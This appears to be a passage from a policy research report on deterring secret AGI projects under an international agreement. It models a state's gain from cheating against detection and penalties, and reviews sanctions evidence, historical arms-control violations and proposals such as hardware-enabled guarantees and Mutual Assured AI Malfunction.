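Armed forces may also be slow to adopt the AI that a secret project produces, just as electricity took decades to spread through the economy. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if military strength still depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, better AI won't help much until factories have built them. The need for mass production matters more for a secret project than for an open one, because a state can hide a data centre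 more easily than a mass mobilisation of industry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead. Very advanced AI might well defeat a country that had only today's AI, but not one that was only slightly behind. Rivals can stay that close cheaply by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, or by stealing the model outright. On a five-level scale of security, in which the top level can hold off a well-resourced state, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three. Lohn said that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year.

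Fast copying is a weaker objection when the project is secret. Nobody can distill a model that has no public users, and a thief has to know the model exists. The rival has also stopped its own work to comply, so it may lack the staff and computing power to use a stolen model quickly. A secret project would therefore probably keep its lead longer than a company does now, although it would have built that lead with fewer resources.

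The gain from a secret AI project depends heavily on whether AI's military value grows gradually or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues argue that a lagging state has little reason to attack if the leader's advantage grows gradually, but a much stronger reason if it arrives abruptly and is decisive. The same distinction applies to cheating. Eighteen months of secret work is worth a great deal if it carries the project past a threshold that gives it control of the rival's networks, but little if it produces a somewhat better military planner. The security leaders Pruet and colleagues interviewed had reached no consensus, and none was confident of predicting the outcome.

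### The American nuclear monopoly

One fairly close historical precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. During those years the United States did not manage to impose its will on the Soviet Union, which rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

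The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had little more than a dozen bombs in 1947, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response, and few Americans wanted to start another war. The monopoly was also short, partly because spies gave Soviet scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. So all three objections to decisiveness applied, in some form, to the atomic bomb.

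The comparison with the American atomic monopoly could still understate what AI would do. AI could help design better AI, so a lead might widen by itself, as the American lead in atomic bombs did not. The United States also chose not to use its monopoly for conquest, and another government might have chosen differently. A leader considering a secret project could reasonably take the American monopoly, which ended in 1949, as evidence that monopolies bring less than expected, but not as proof that an AI monopoly would.

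The end of the monopoly also showed that governments can be slow to believe in a rival's breakthrough. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet test, but some senior officials in Washington doubted the result until they saw corroborating intelligence. The institute thinks superintelligence will leave no comparable physical evidence. A state cannot coerce rivals with an advantage they don't believe in, so it might have to demonstrate the advantage first, which would warn other states while its lead might still be too small to matter.

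### Could the gain be infinite?

Some people think that no probability of detection short of certainty could deter a state, because world domination, or escape from a rival's domination, is worth any risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes states that see coming second as an infinite loss and rationally give up safety for speed. In the threshold formula, G/(rG + L), the required detection probability approaches 1/r as G grows. If denial is certain (r = 1), this limit is 100%. If denial is even slightly uncertain, the limit is above 100%, so no probability of detection is enough to deter the state once G is large enough.

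The argument holds only if a decisive advantage is worth infinitely more than what the state already has. Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to estimate its value in *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips. A state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at 2 to 10 times the status quo, depending on how much of the world's resources it would otherwise expect to have. A state mostly content with its position would put the figure near 1. Even at 10, the gain from winning, V, is large but finite, at nine times the value of what the state already has.

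It also requires every cost to be finite, which is hard to reconcile with the belief behind it. If domination by a rival is infinitely bad, then so is a detected violation that might prompt the rival to race and win. Human extinction is presumably no better than domination, and the project carries some risk of that too. With both gains and costs infinite, the formula gives no answer.

The argument for cheating also assumes that a state that complies has no chance of winning the prize. But an agreement may expire or collapse, and a state that complied today could still win the prize later. If any chance at an infinite prize is infinitely valuable, then complying is infinitely valuable too, and cheating is no longer obviously better.

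Finally, the argument works only if the leader reasons this way even about tiny probabilities. One chance in a billion of an infinite prize has the same expected value as an even chance, so the leader would have as much reason to pursue a hopeless project as a promising one. A government that accepted this argument would already be spending everything it had on any scheme with some chance of delivering world domination, and no government does this.

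A finite gain could still be very large. If a leader values a decisive advantage at 1,000 times the loss and thinks the project has an even chance of success, G is about 500. The threshold is then 99.8%, and deterrence is possible only if the denial chance is at least that high. No verification system is likely to deter that leader, so the fact that the gain is finite makes no practical difference.

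### Cheating out of fear

A government that suspects its rival of cheating no longer sees compliance as safe (see the first section), which raises G even if the prize stays the same.

In the example with a G of 2, suppose the government sees a 15% chance that its rival is cheating and thinks a cheating rival would have a 20% chance of achieving a decisive advantage. If being dominated would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from complying is 3. A secret project that halved this danger by keeping pace would be worth another 1.5, raising G to 3.5 and the threshold from 67% to 78%. If the government instead sees a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, G is 7 and the threshold is 88%. The loss from being caught stays at 1, because a state caught cheating faces the same danger from its rival as before.

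Better monitoring therefore raises the chance of catching a violator. It also lowers the detection probability needed to deter violations, because each side becomes less afraid that the other is cheating.

Tan's model is an extreme case of the defensive motive. Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader receives the prize V while the follower receives nothing. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that does damage D to each state, whoever deployed it. Leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I and following is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term cancels, so a state prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

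If a system is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster would cost 1,000, each state will race for any prize worth more than 12.5, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because rational states deploy there despite expecting to lose. Doubling the cost of the disaster widens the region by raising its upper limit to 512.5 while the lower limit stays the same. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state avoids the disaster by waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

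The disaster cancels because Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway. A restraint agreement is meant to prevent that. If the rival would deploy with probability s, only that share of the disaster cancels, and cheating is worthwhile when the prize V exceeds [I + (1 − s)(1 − π)D]/π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 262.5 if the rival is certain to comply, 225 if there is a 15% chance it is cheating, and 37.5 if the chance is 90%. A moderately trusted agreement would therefore keep states out of most of the suicide region, but a badly distrusted one would not.

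Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race before a race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A working agreement is closer to their model, and a collapsing one is closer to Tan's.

Tan also describes a "saviour premium", the extra value a state sees in going first because it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If it rates its own system 80% safe and the rival's 70%, going first cuts the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 if a disaster means a loss of 1,000. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the state would race even if there were no prize. Again, this holds only if the rival would otherwise deploy. But most governments probably trust their own engineers more than their adversary's, which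 makes suspecting that a rival will deploy more dangerous than it would be if only the prize mattered.

### A reply to the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assume and revise them in three steps. The table shows what one state receives in each outcome.

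| Outcome | Advocate's view | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to do so. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of the payoffs in that game. They lower the value of a mutual race because of dangers such as loss of control, preventive war and nuclear instability. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not dominate anyone. They raise the value of mutual restraint because it allows joint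 work on safety and reduces the risk of war.

They intend only the order of the numbers to matter, but treating them as real quantities shows how much the last step changes the result. Before that step, even a slight doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice, whereas afterwards restraint is better as long as the state believes the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in three. On this reading, making compliance valuable does more to stabilise an agreement than persuading governments to expect less from AGI.

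They also reply that racing persuades an opponent that restraint is impossible, while holding back makes the opponent less likely to race. This is a good argument against an open race, but it is weaker against a secret project, which alarms nobody until others discover it. The cheating state may therefore hope to race without provoking its opponent to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and in that case racing is the better choice in all four columns.

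### What Washington and Beijing believe about AGI

The size of G depends on how much governments believe AGI is worth. American officials have often talked as if the first country to build it would win everything. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty".

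Slogans are poor evidence of what a president would risk, and American officials do not all think alike. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing to build AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. American companies have pursued AGI more consistently than the government has.

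There is more doubt about Beijing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a US–China race to AGI misleading, because China's strategy put long-term development first. In 2026, Lohn similarly described American companies as racing for the most capable systems at any cost, in the hope of runaway advantages, and China as racing for reach, with free models that are good enough for many uses. He warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most advanced systems. China was blocking American AI services and, according to the US commerce secretary, had not yet bought any of the advanced chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

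Other observers read the evidence differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is pursuing AGI and wide adoption together, and quotes the chief executive of Alibaba calling superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* says China's national government shares the goal of AGI. After the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, an article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment meant Chinese laboratories were neglecting frontier AI.

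Some of this disagreement comes from vocabulary. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about Chinese intentions, a sceptic grants that Beijing is "all in" on AI but says this is not the same as racing towards AGI. The believer answers that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, stressed developing AGI in 2023. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese and American developers mean different things by "AGI". It describes the Chinese push for AGI as a bottom-up movement that is gaining influence among top leaders, and Beijing as exploring AGI rather than racing towards it.

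On balance, the doubters seem right that Beijing has not organised its policy around being first. That suggests a lower G for China today, but it is weak evidence about a state that would later violate an agreement. Beijing would have little reason to accept burdensome limits on AI unless it had come to see advanced AI as extraordinarily powerful, and the same belief would make cheating tempting. By pressing for an agreement, Washington would also show Beijing how much it thought was at stake. Public documents are also a poor guide to secret plans, and CSIS expects China to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses.

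A verification system should therefore not rely on China's current indifference to decisive AI advantage. It would also have to deter the United States, whose leaders already describe that advantage in the terms most likely to produce a large G.

### How an agreement's terms change the gain

Negotiators have little influence over a leader's ambitions, but they can affect how far ahead a violator would get. Aarne and Petrie propose comparing agreements by how much each raises the first defector's chance of winning the race that follows. They study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can report what the chip has computed or block forbidden work.

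In their model two rival blocs have an agreement whose value to each is 1. If one defects, the other follows as soon as it finds out, and one of them eventually wins. Winning is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance of catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, defection doesn't pay as long as

W(1 − d)w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. The paper suggests that chips which reveal violations quickly could probably keep that chance below 74%, since quick detection brings it back towards 50%.

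The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56%. If W is above about 2.2, the limit is below 50%, so defection is worthwhile even if the other side detects it immediately and each side is equally likely to win the race. Aarne and Petrie give a range of 2 to 10 for states that value resources in proportion to their amount, and most of that range is above 2.2. They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, and allowing for this would make defection somewhat more tempting. However, the only punishment in the model is the renewed race. Sanctions or other penalties would make agreements more stable than they are in the model.

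An agreement could build its rules into the chips, so that they refuse to train a forbidden model, or it could use the chips only to verify what each side is doing. Aarne and Petrie expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases. Built-in rules are harder to break, but a state that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while the rules still held its rivals back. Under a verification-only agreement, the others can abandon the limits as soon as they detect a violation. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a violation that could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responds, which with near-real-time monitoring would have to happen within hours.

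The test favours a slowdown over a complete pause when applied to the designs in the first section. Suppose a secret project could work for eighteen months at the pace everyone kept before the agreement. It would end up eighteen months ahead under a pause, but only nine months ahead if the agreement let open development continue at half that pace. However, a slowdown also brings dangerous capabilities sooner than a pause would and gives inspectors more permitted work to check.

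Sharing the benefits of AI also lowers G by making compliance more valuable. The parties could give each other access to their best permitted models, or do all frontier work in a joint project. Tan similarly finds that the suicide region disappears if the follower receives a large enough share of the prize. With the numbers used earlier, the follower would need about 49% of the prize for states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. But a state that had just won a decisive advantage by cheating could ignore a promise to share it.

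Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing, and limiting military forces to roughly their present size. The first measure would not stop a secret project running on chips that never had the disabling mechanism. Limits on forces might help more, because a violator that needed a vast new fleet of drones to exploit its AI would also have to break those limits, and that violation would be easier to see. The limits would not help against an advantage gained through cyberattacks or persuasion.

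## What sanctions and other penalties short of force cost a caught state

A leader who has estimated the gain from a secret project must still guess the penalty for getting caught. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then arguing about how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Iklé argued that detection deters only if a response follows. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes him as writing that even a very high probability of detection won't deter a state that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

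*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND memorandum by Iklé, lists the possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might react politically, restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, or go beyond that position. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought economic sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and that the injured government might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.

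Restoring the military position is a weak deterrent too. A violator gains if it goes undetected and ends up level if it is caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the threshold formula, this is a denial chance of 100% with a loss, L, of 0. The threshold is then 100%, because at any lower chance of detection the state has something to gain and nothing to lose. This slightly overstates the case, since a violator that valued the agreement loses something when its rival returns to development. Iklé concluded that a government had to show beforehand that it would make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

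L therefore has to come from penalties. Those short of force include trade embargoes, frozen assets, diplomatic isolation and exclusion from any joint AI projects under the agreement. Only the economic penalties have enough data for us to measure their effects.

### Why other states can punish only so much

Only the UN Security Council can require every UN member state to impose sanctions. The United States and China, the two states most likely to run a secret AI project, are permanent members of the Council, so either can veto those sanctions.

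The other parties would have to assemble a coalition instead. Roberts observes that states join one readily only when the cheating threatens them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. A project aimed at a decisive advantage would threaten nearly everybody, which ought to make a coalition easier to assemble. But an undeclared data centre in its sixth month would not obviously be such a project, and governments that wanted to keep trading with the accused state could dispute the evidence. Roberts thinks governments often find disputing evidence more convenient than acting on it.

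Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello 2025) cites an estimate that they usually cost the sender 1% to 2% of its trade with the target. That is a small amount when the target is a small country, but a break with China or the United States would be expensive for most governments. Even against a middling power, senders tend to exempt the goods that matter most. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and trade but left out oil, partly because members feared damaging their own economies and partly because they feared a wider war. Italy completed the conquest, and the League lifted the sanctions.

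A great power can also retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and began requiring export licences for several rare earths. These metals are used in magnets for cars and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Some carmakers ran short of magnets and stopped production. About five weeks later the United States cut its tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10%. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, and within three weeks both sides had shelved their plans. Each government could hurt the other badly, but neither kept its heaviest penalty in place for two months.

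Penalties already in force reduce L as well, because L counts only what a state loses by being caught rather than complying. If China cannot buy the best American chips while it keeps an agreement, a threat to withhold them adds nothing to L. Iacoviello sees little expectation that Washington will lift its controls on chip-making technology whatever China does, and argues more generally that a target has no reason to change its behaviour if it thinks sanctions are permanent. An agreement that allowed chip sales would give China something to lose if caught, but also more chips, some of which might end up in a secret project.

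### How much sanctions damage an economy

*The impact of UN and US economic sanctions on GDP growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015) compared growth between 1976 and 2012 in 160 countries, 67 of which came under sanctions at some point. UN sanctions cut annual growth in income per head by more than 2 percentage points on average. The effect lasted ten years and left income per head 25.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Comprehensive UN embargoes, which cover almost all economic activity, cut annual growth by more than 5 percentage points.

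Sanctions by the United States did much less, reducing growth by 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year for seven years. Neuenkirch and Neumeier put the total loss at 13.4%, but seven years at 1 point a year add up to only about 7%, so it seems safer to assume the damage is somewhere between the two. In later work, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier found that sanctions also reduce trade and foreign investment, and that financial sanctions and unilateral American ones account for most of the harm.

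Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) estimated the cost of sanctions to target states case by case in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The average cost was 3.3% of national income in cases they counted as successes and 1.6% in failures, excluding Iraq, where the damage was exceptionally large. It was 4.3% where senders combined financial sanctions with restrictions on both imports and exports.

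None of these figures carries over easily to a great power. Countries under sanctions are often at war or going through a coup, which would have hurt their growth anyway, and statistical controls can remove only some of that effect. The targets are also small. In the Hufbauer study's median case, the sender's economy was nearly 105 times the size of the target's. No coalition will outweigh the United States or China by anything close to that much.

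### Do sanctions make states give in?

Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions succeeded at least partly in 70 of 204 cases (34%) between 1914 and 2000. Sanctions meant to weaken an adversary's military potential, the goal closest to stopping a secret AI project, succeeded in 9 of 29 cases (31%). They counted a case as a success if the sender achieved even part of its goal and sanctions contributed something to the result.

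In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study had claimed in 115 cases. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of them. In 8 he saw no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and 3 were impossible to judge. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases. Pape thinks modern states can absorb a great deal of economic pain because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than yield to foreigners, competent officials find substitutes for missing goods, and unpopular rulers push the burden onto their opponents.

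Both success rates measure how often sanctions make a state stop. In the threshold formula, that affects r, the chance of denial, while the economic damage counts toward L. A government that loses a tenth of its national income and continues anyway has suffered a large L, and it might never have started had it foreseen the loss. Pape's recount is therefore mainly a reason to set r close to 0 when sanctions are the only response. Another reason is that successful attempts to weaken a military rival in the Hufbauer study lasted 6.2 years on average, and an eighteen-month project would finish long before then.

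A record of imposed sanctions can also leave out the threats that worked. Suppose twenty governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and give up the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. A count of imposed sanctions would show five failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions deterred fifteen of the twenty governments.

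Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. He finds that the effect was strongest on states that relied on American trade and protection, although sanctions have done badly since then at stopping programmes already under way. His evidence combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* says that nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Other things changed in those decades too, but the link with dependence on the United States is difficult to explain without the threat of sanctions. Iacoviello likewise reports that the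 success rate of sanctions rises above 50% when researchers count threats as well as imposed sanctions.

This is a good reply to Pape, and it makes sanctions look more useful for deterring violations than for ending them. It is less reassuring about AI, because under Miller's account states with little to lose will go ahead, and China and the United States depend less on other countries' goodwill than South Korea or Taiwan did in the 1970s. Past relations also matter, since sanctions in the Hufbauer study succeeded 46% of the time between countries on cordial terms and 19% of the time between antagonists.

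### Four violations and what they cost

**Iraq** had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. During the 1980s it built a large secret weapons programme alongside them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), inspectors largely missed the programme, which came to light only in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, blames an inspection system designed around declared facilities and thinks Iraq came close to a bomb despite the inspections. Iraq faced no sanctions for the nuclear violation before the war.

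The Security Council imposed a near-total embargo on Iraq in 1990 for invading Kuwait, and kept it in place after the war until Iraq could show that it had given up its banned weapons. The sanctions lasted until 2003, and Iraqi incomes fell by more than half. Support for the sanctions still weakened. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes how several Council members wanted to return to normal and profitable relations within a few years. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles, because Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without proving it. For much of the 1990s, then, Iraq was being punished for weapons it no longer had. A penalty like that deters less than its size suggests, because a state expects to suffer it whether or not it disarms.

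The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the programme the convention banned, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Convincing evidence came only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

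The United States and Britain raised the Soviet biological weapons programme privately, President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and the three governments set up a joint process to end it. Nobody imposed sanctions. Roberts points out that the United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response. It had also damaged its credibility in the 1980s by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of chemical and biological attacks in Asia, which failed to convince its own allies. The case is an awkward precedent for AI because the work took place in laboratories that resembled civilian ones and stayed mostly hidden for seventeen years despite its enormous staff.

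**North Korea** admitted nuclear inspectors in 1992, and within months their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It first tested a bomb in 2006, so the outside world had about fourteen years' warning. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to a deal in 1994. But the deal gave North Korea fuel oil and the promise of two reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production. Koch and colleagues say that once it was signed, the United States moved from threats to inducements. For several years the violation had probably left North Korea better off, which makes L negative.

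The UN imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test and later made them much harsher, but they did not end the nuclear programme. By 2007 the United States had little left to threaten. Hufbauer and colleagues noted that year that it had already cut off almost all trade with North Korea, and that China and South Korea were reluctant to impose stiff sanctions of their own.

**Russia** broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and began deploying the missile about three years later. The direct economic penalty was American export restrictions on two Russian companies. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, which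 freed both countries to build such missiles.

Better detection might have changed the Iraqi and Soviet cases, where the violators went unpunished for years because nobody could prove what they were doing. It would have done little in the North Korean and Russian cases, where governments knew about the plutonium and the missile well before either state had a finished weapon in service but failed to agree on a response that either state feared.

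The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is the clearest support for Iklé, and the one violation on which the Reagan administration and its critics agreed. American negotiators had thought such a breach very unlikely because a huge radar was almost certain to be seen. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leaders also expected detection, but built the radar anyway because they assumed the response would be tolerable. The United States insisted for more than six years that the radar come down, and the Soviet Union gave way under Mikhail Gorbachev. This is the only one of Koch and colleagues' four cases that ended peacefully in compliance. Their sample contains only broken agreements, so it cannot show how often fear of a response keeps states in compliance. Pressure that takes six years to work would also be too slow to stop a project that needs eighteen months.

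### An estimate of L for a large economy

The sanctions on Russia since 2022 are the best recent evidence of what a broad coalition can do to a large economy. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, equal to roughly a sixth of a year's GDP, and cut its main banks off from much of the world's financial system. Before the invasion, the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to grow by 2.8% in 2022. It shrank by 1% to 2% instead, which left GDP about 4% below the forecast. The economy then grew faster in 2023 and 2024 than had been forecast before the invasion, and by the end of 2024 GDP had roughly caught up with the forecast level.

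GDP overstates Russia's recovery, because it counts shells and tanks that do nothing for living standards. But the sanctions also had gaps. Iacoviello attributes the resilience of Russian trade to weak enforcement and to business rerouted through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. He adds that the milder sanctions of 2014 to 2022 had given Russia eight years to prepare. A loss of 4% of GDP a year for ten years, or 40% of one year's GDP in total, is therefore a fairly generous estimate of what such a coalition could inflict.

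If only the United States punished China, or only China punished the United States, the loss would probably be smaller. China's exports to the United States were worth about 3% of its GDP in 2024. They fell by about a fifth in 2025, but sales elsewhere more than made up the difference, and China still reported growth of about 5%. For a long break in trade between the two, a loss of 1% of GDP a year, or 10% of one year's GDP over a decade, seems reasonable. A sudden cut-off of chips or rare earths could do more damage for a year or two, until the target found substitutes or the other side lifted the ban.

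For an upper limit, suppose a great power suffered as much as the average target of UN sanctions in Neuenkirch and Neumeier's study. If the 25.5% shortfall built up evenly over ten years, the total loss would be 140% of a year's GDP. A loss this large is hard to imagine for a state that can veto UN sanctions. All three figures are rough calculations from evidence about other situations, and they leave out anything else a leader cares about, such as prestige, that GDP doesn't measure.

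With a denial chance of 0, the threshold is G/L, so penalties can deter only gains smaller than L. Putting a decisive advantage on the same scale takes two more assumptions. The first is that the leader values it at twice the status quo, the low end of Aarne and Petrie's range. The second is that the status quo is worth all of the country's future income, which comes to about 33 years of GDP if the discount rate is 3 percentage points above the economy's growth rate. A decisive advantage then adds another 33 years of GDP, and a 1% chance of one is worth a third of a year's GDP. The table leaves out the cost of the project and the risk of catastrophe.

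| Gain from the secret project | Size (share of a year's GDP) | Threshold if L = 10% | If L = 40% | If L = 140% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small commercial lead | 5% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Growth half a point faster for ten years | 28% | impossible | 69% | 20% |
| A 1% chance of a decisive advantage | 33% | impossible | 83% | 24% |
| A 5% chance of a decisive advantage | 167% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

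Economic penalties could thus deter a state from cheating for a modest commercial benefit, even if inspectors missed a good share of violations. But even if detection were certain and a coalition as strong as the one against Russia imposed the penalties, a leader would still cheat if the project had more than a 1.2% chance of producing a decisive advantage. The limit is 0.3% for penalties from a single rival and 4.2% for UN-level penalties.

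Allowing for the possibility of catastrophe makes deterrence easier, but in the previous section's example the gain was still twice the loss, so penalties alone would not deter the state.

Leaders may also feel only part of L. If a ruler can shift three quarters of the damage onto people with no political influence, a national loss of 40% of a year's GDP affects the decision only as much as a loss of 10%. This may be one reason sanctions in the Hufbauer study succeeded less often against autocracies (28% of cases) than against democracies (47%). The sanctions also may not last ten years if the project succeeds. A state that is caught in the sixth month and wins a decisive advantage in the eighteenth would endure them for only one year.

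### Making the penalty larger

The evidence favours imposing the full penalty at once. Hufbauer and colleagues found that tightening sanctions slowly gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its public, and Iacoviello sees the same pattern in Italy in the 1930s and Russia after 2014. But a broad coalition usually needs months to agree on severe measures. The 1990 embargo on Iraq took days, after Iraq had openly invaded Kuwait and endangered the world's oil supply. A suspicious data centre is unlikely to unite countries in the same way.

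Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow, as a War on the Rocks article on verifying an AI agreement proposes. Koch and colleagues recommend similar planning for arms control in general. Miller's findings suggest that writing penalties into domestic law can make them believable. A legislature can still repeal such a law when enforcing it would hurt its own country, but repeal takes time and happens in public, so the threat is harder to abandon quietly.

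Potential violators are also preparing for sanctions. China has stepped up its efforts to trade in its own currency and build payment systems outside Western control, which Iacoviello links partly to the sanctions on Russia. CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* calculates that countries under Western or UN sanctions now produce 29% of the world's output, up from less than 4% in the early 1960s, so a newly punished state would have many other sanctioned countries to trade with. Even if advance planning by the sanctioning states doubled L from 40% to 80% of a year's GDP, penalties alone could offset only a 2.4% chance of a decisive advantage, up from 1.2%.

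## Stopping a detected project by sabotage or attack

Economic penalties fail to deter a state from pursuing a large gain because the state can absorb them and keep the gain. Sabotage or a military attack might take the gain away. Either would deter mainly by raising r, the chance that a response to timely detection denies the gain, though the damage to the state would also add to its loss, L.

Under the previous section's assumptions, a leader who sees a 5% chance of a decisive advantage expects a gain of 167% of a year's GDP. Sanctions costing 40% of GDP would not deter that leader even if detection were certain. If other states could also stop a detected project nine times out of ten, an 88% chance of detection would be enough to deter the leader.

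Force must be very reliable to deter a state that stands to gain much more than it would lose if caught. Suppose the gain, G, is ten times the loss, L. The detection probability needed for deterrence is G/(rG + L), where r is the probability that the response stops a detected project. If the response is certain to work, this threshold is 10/11, or 91%. If it fails one time in ten, the threshold is 10/(9 + 1), or 100%, because a caught state still expects a gain equal to its loss. At any lower r, even certain detection would not deter it. A more destructive attack could compensate, since doubling the loss would bring the threshold back to 91% with r still at 0.9.

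An attack denies the gain only if other governments decide to attack, the attack destroys the parts that matter, and the violator cannot rebuild in time. If each of these is 95% likely, r is only 86%, which is too low to deter a violator when the gain is ten times the loss.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterring bids for AI dominance through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a stand-off in which rivals would sabotage any such bid. They think the stand-off already exists and that governments only have to recognise it.

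The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a state would almost certainly notice a nuclear attack, so nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on finding anything hidden. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival gains the advantage, so it must first find the project.

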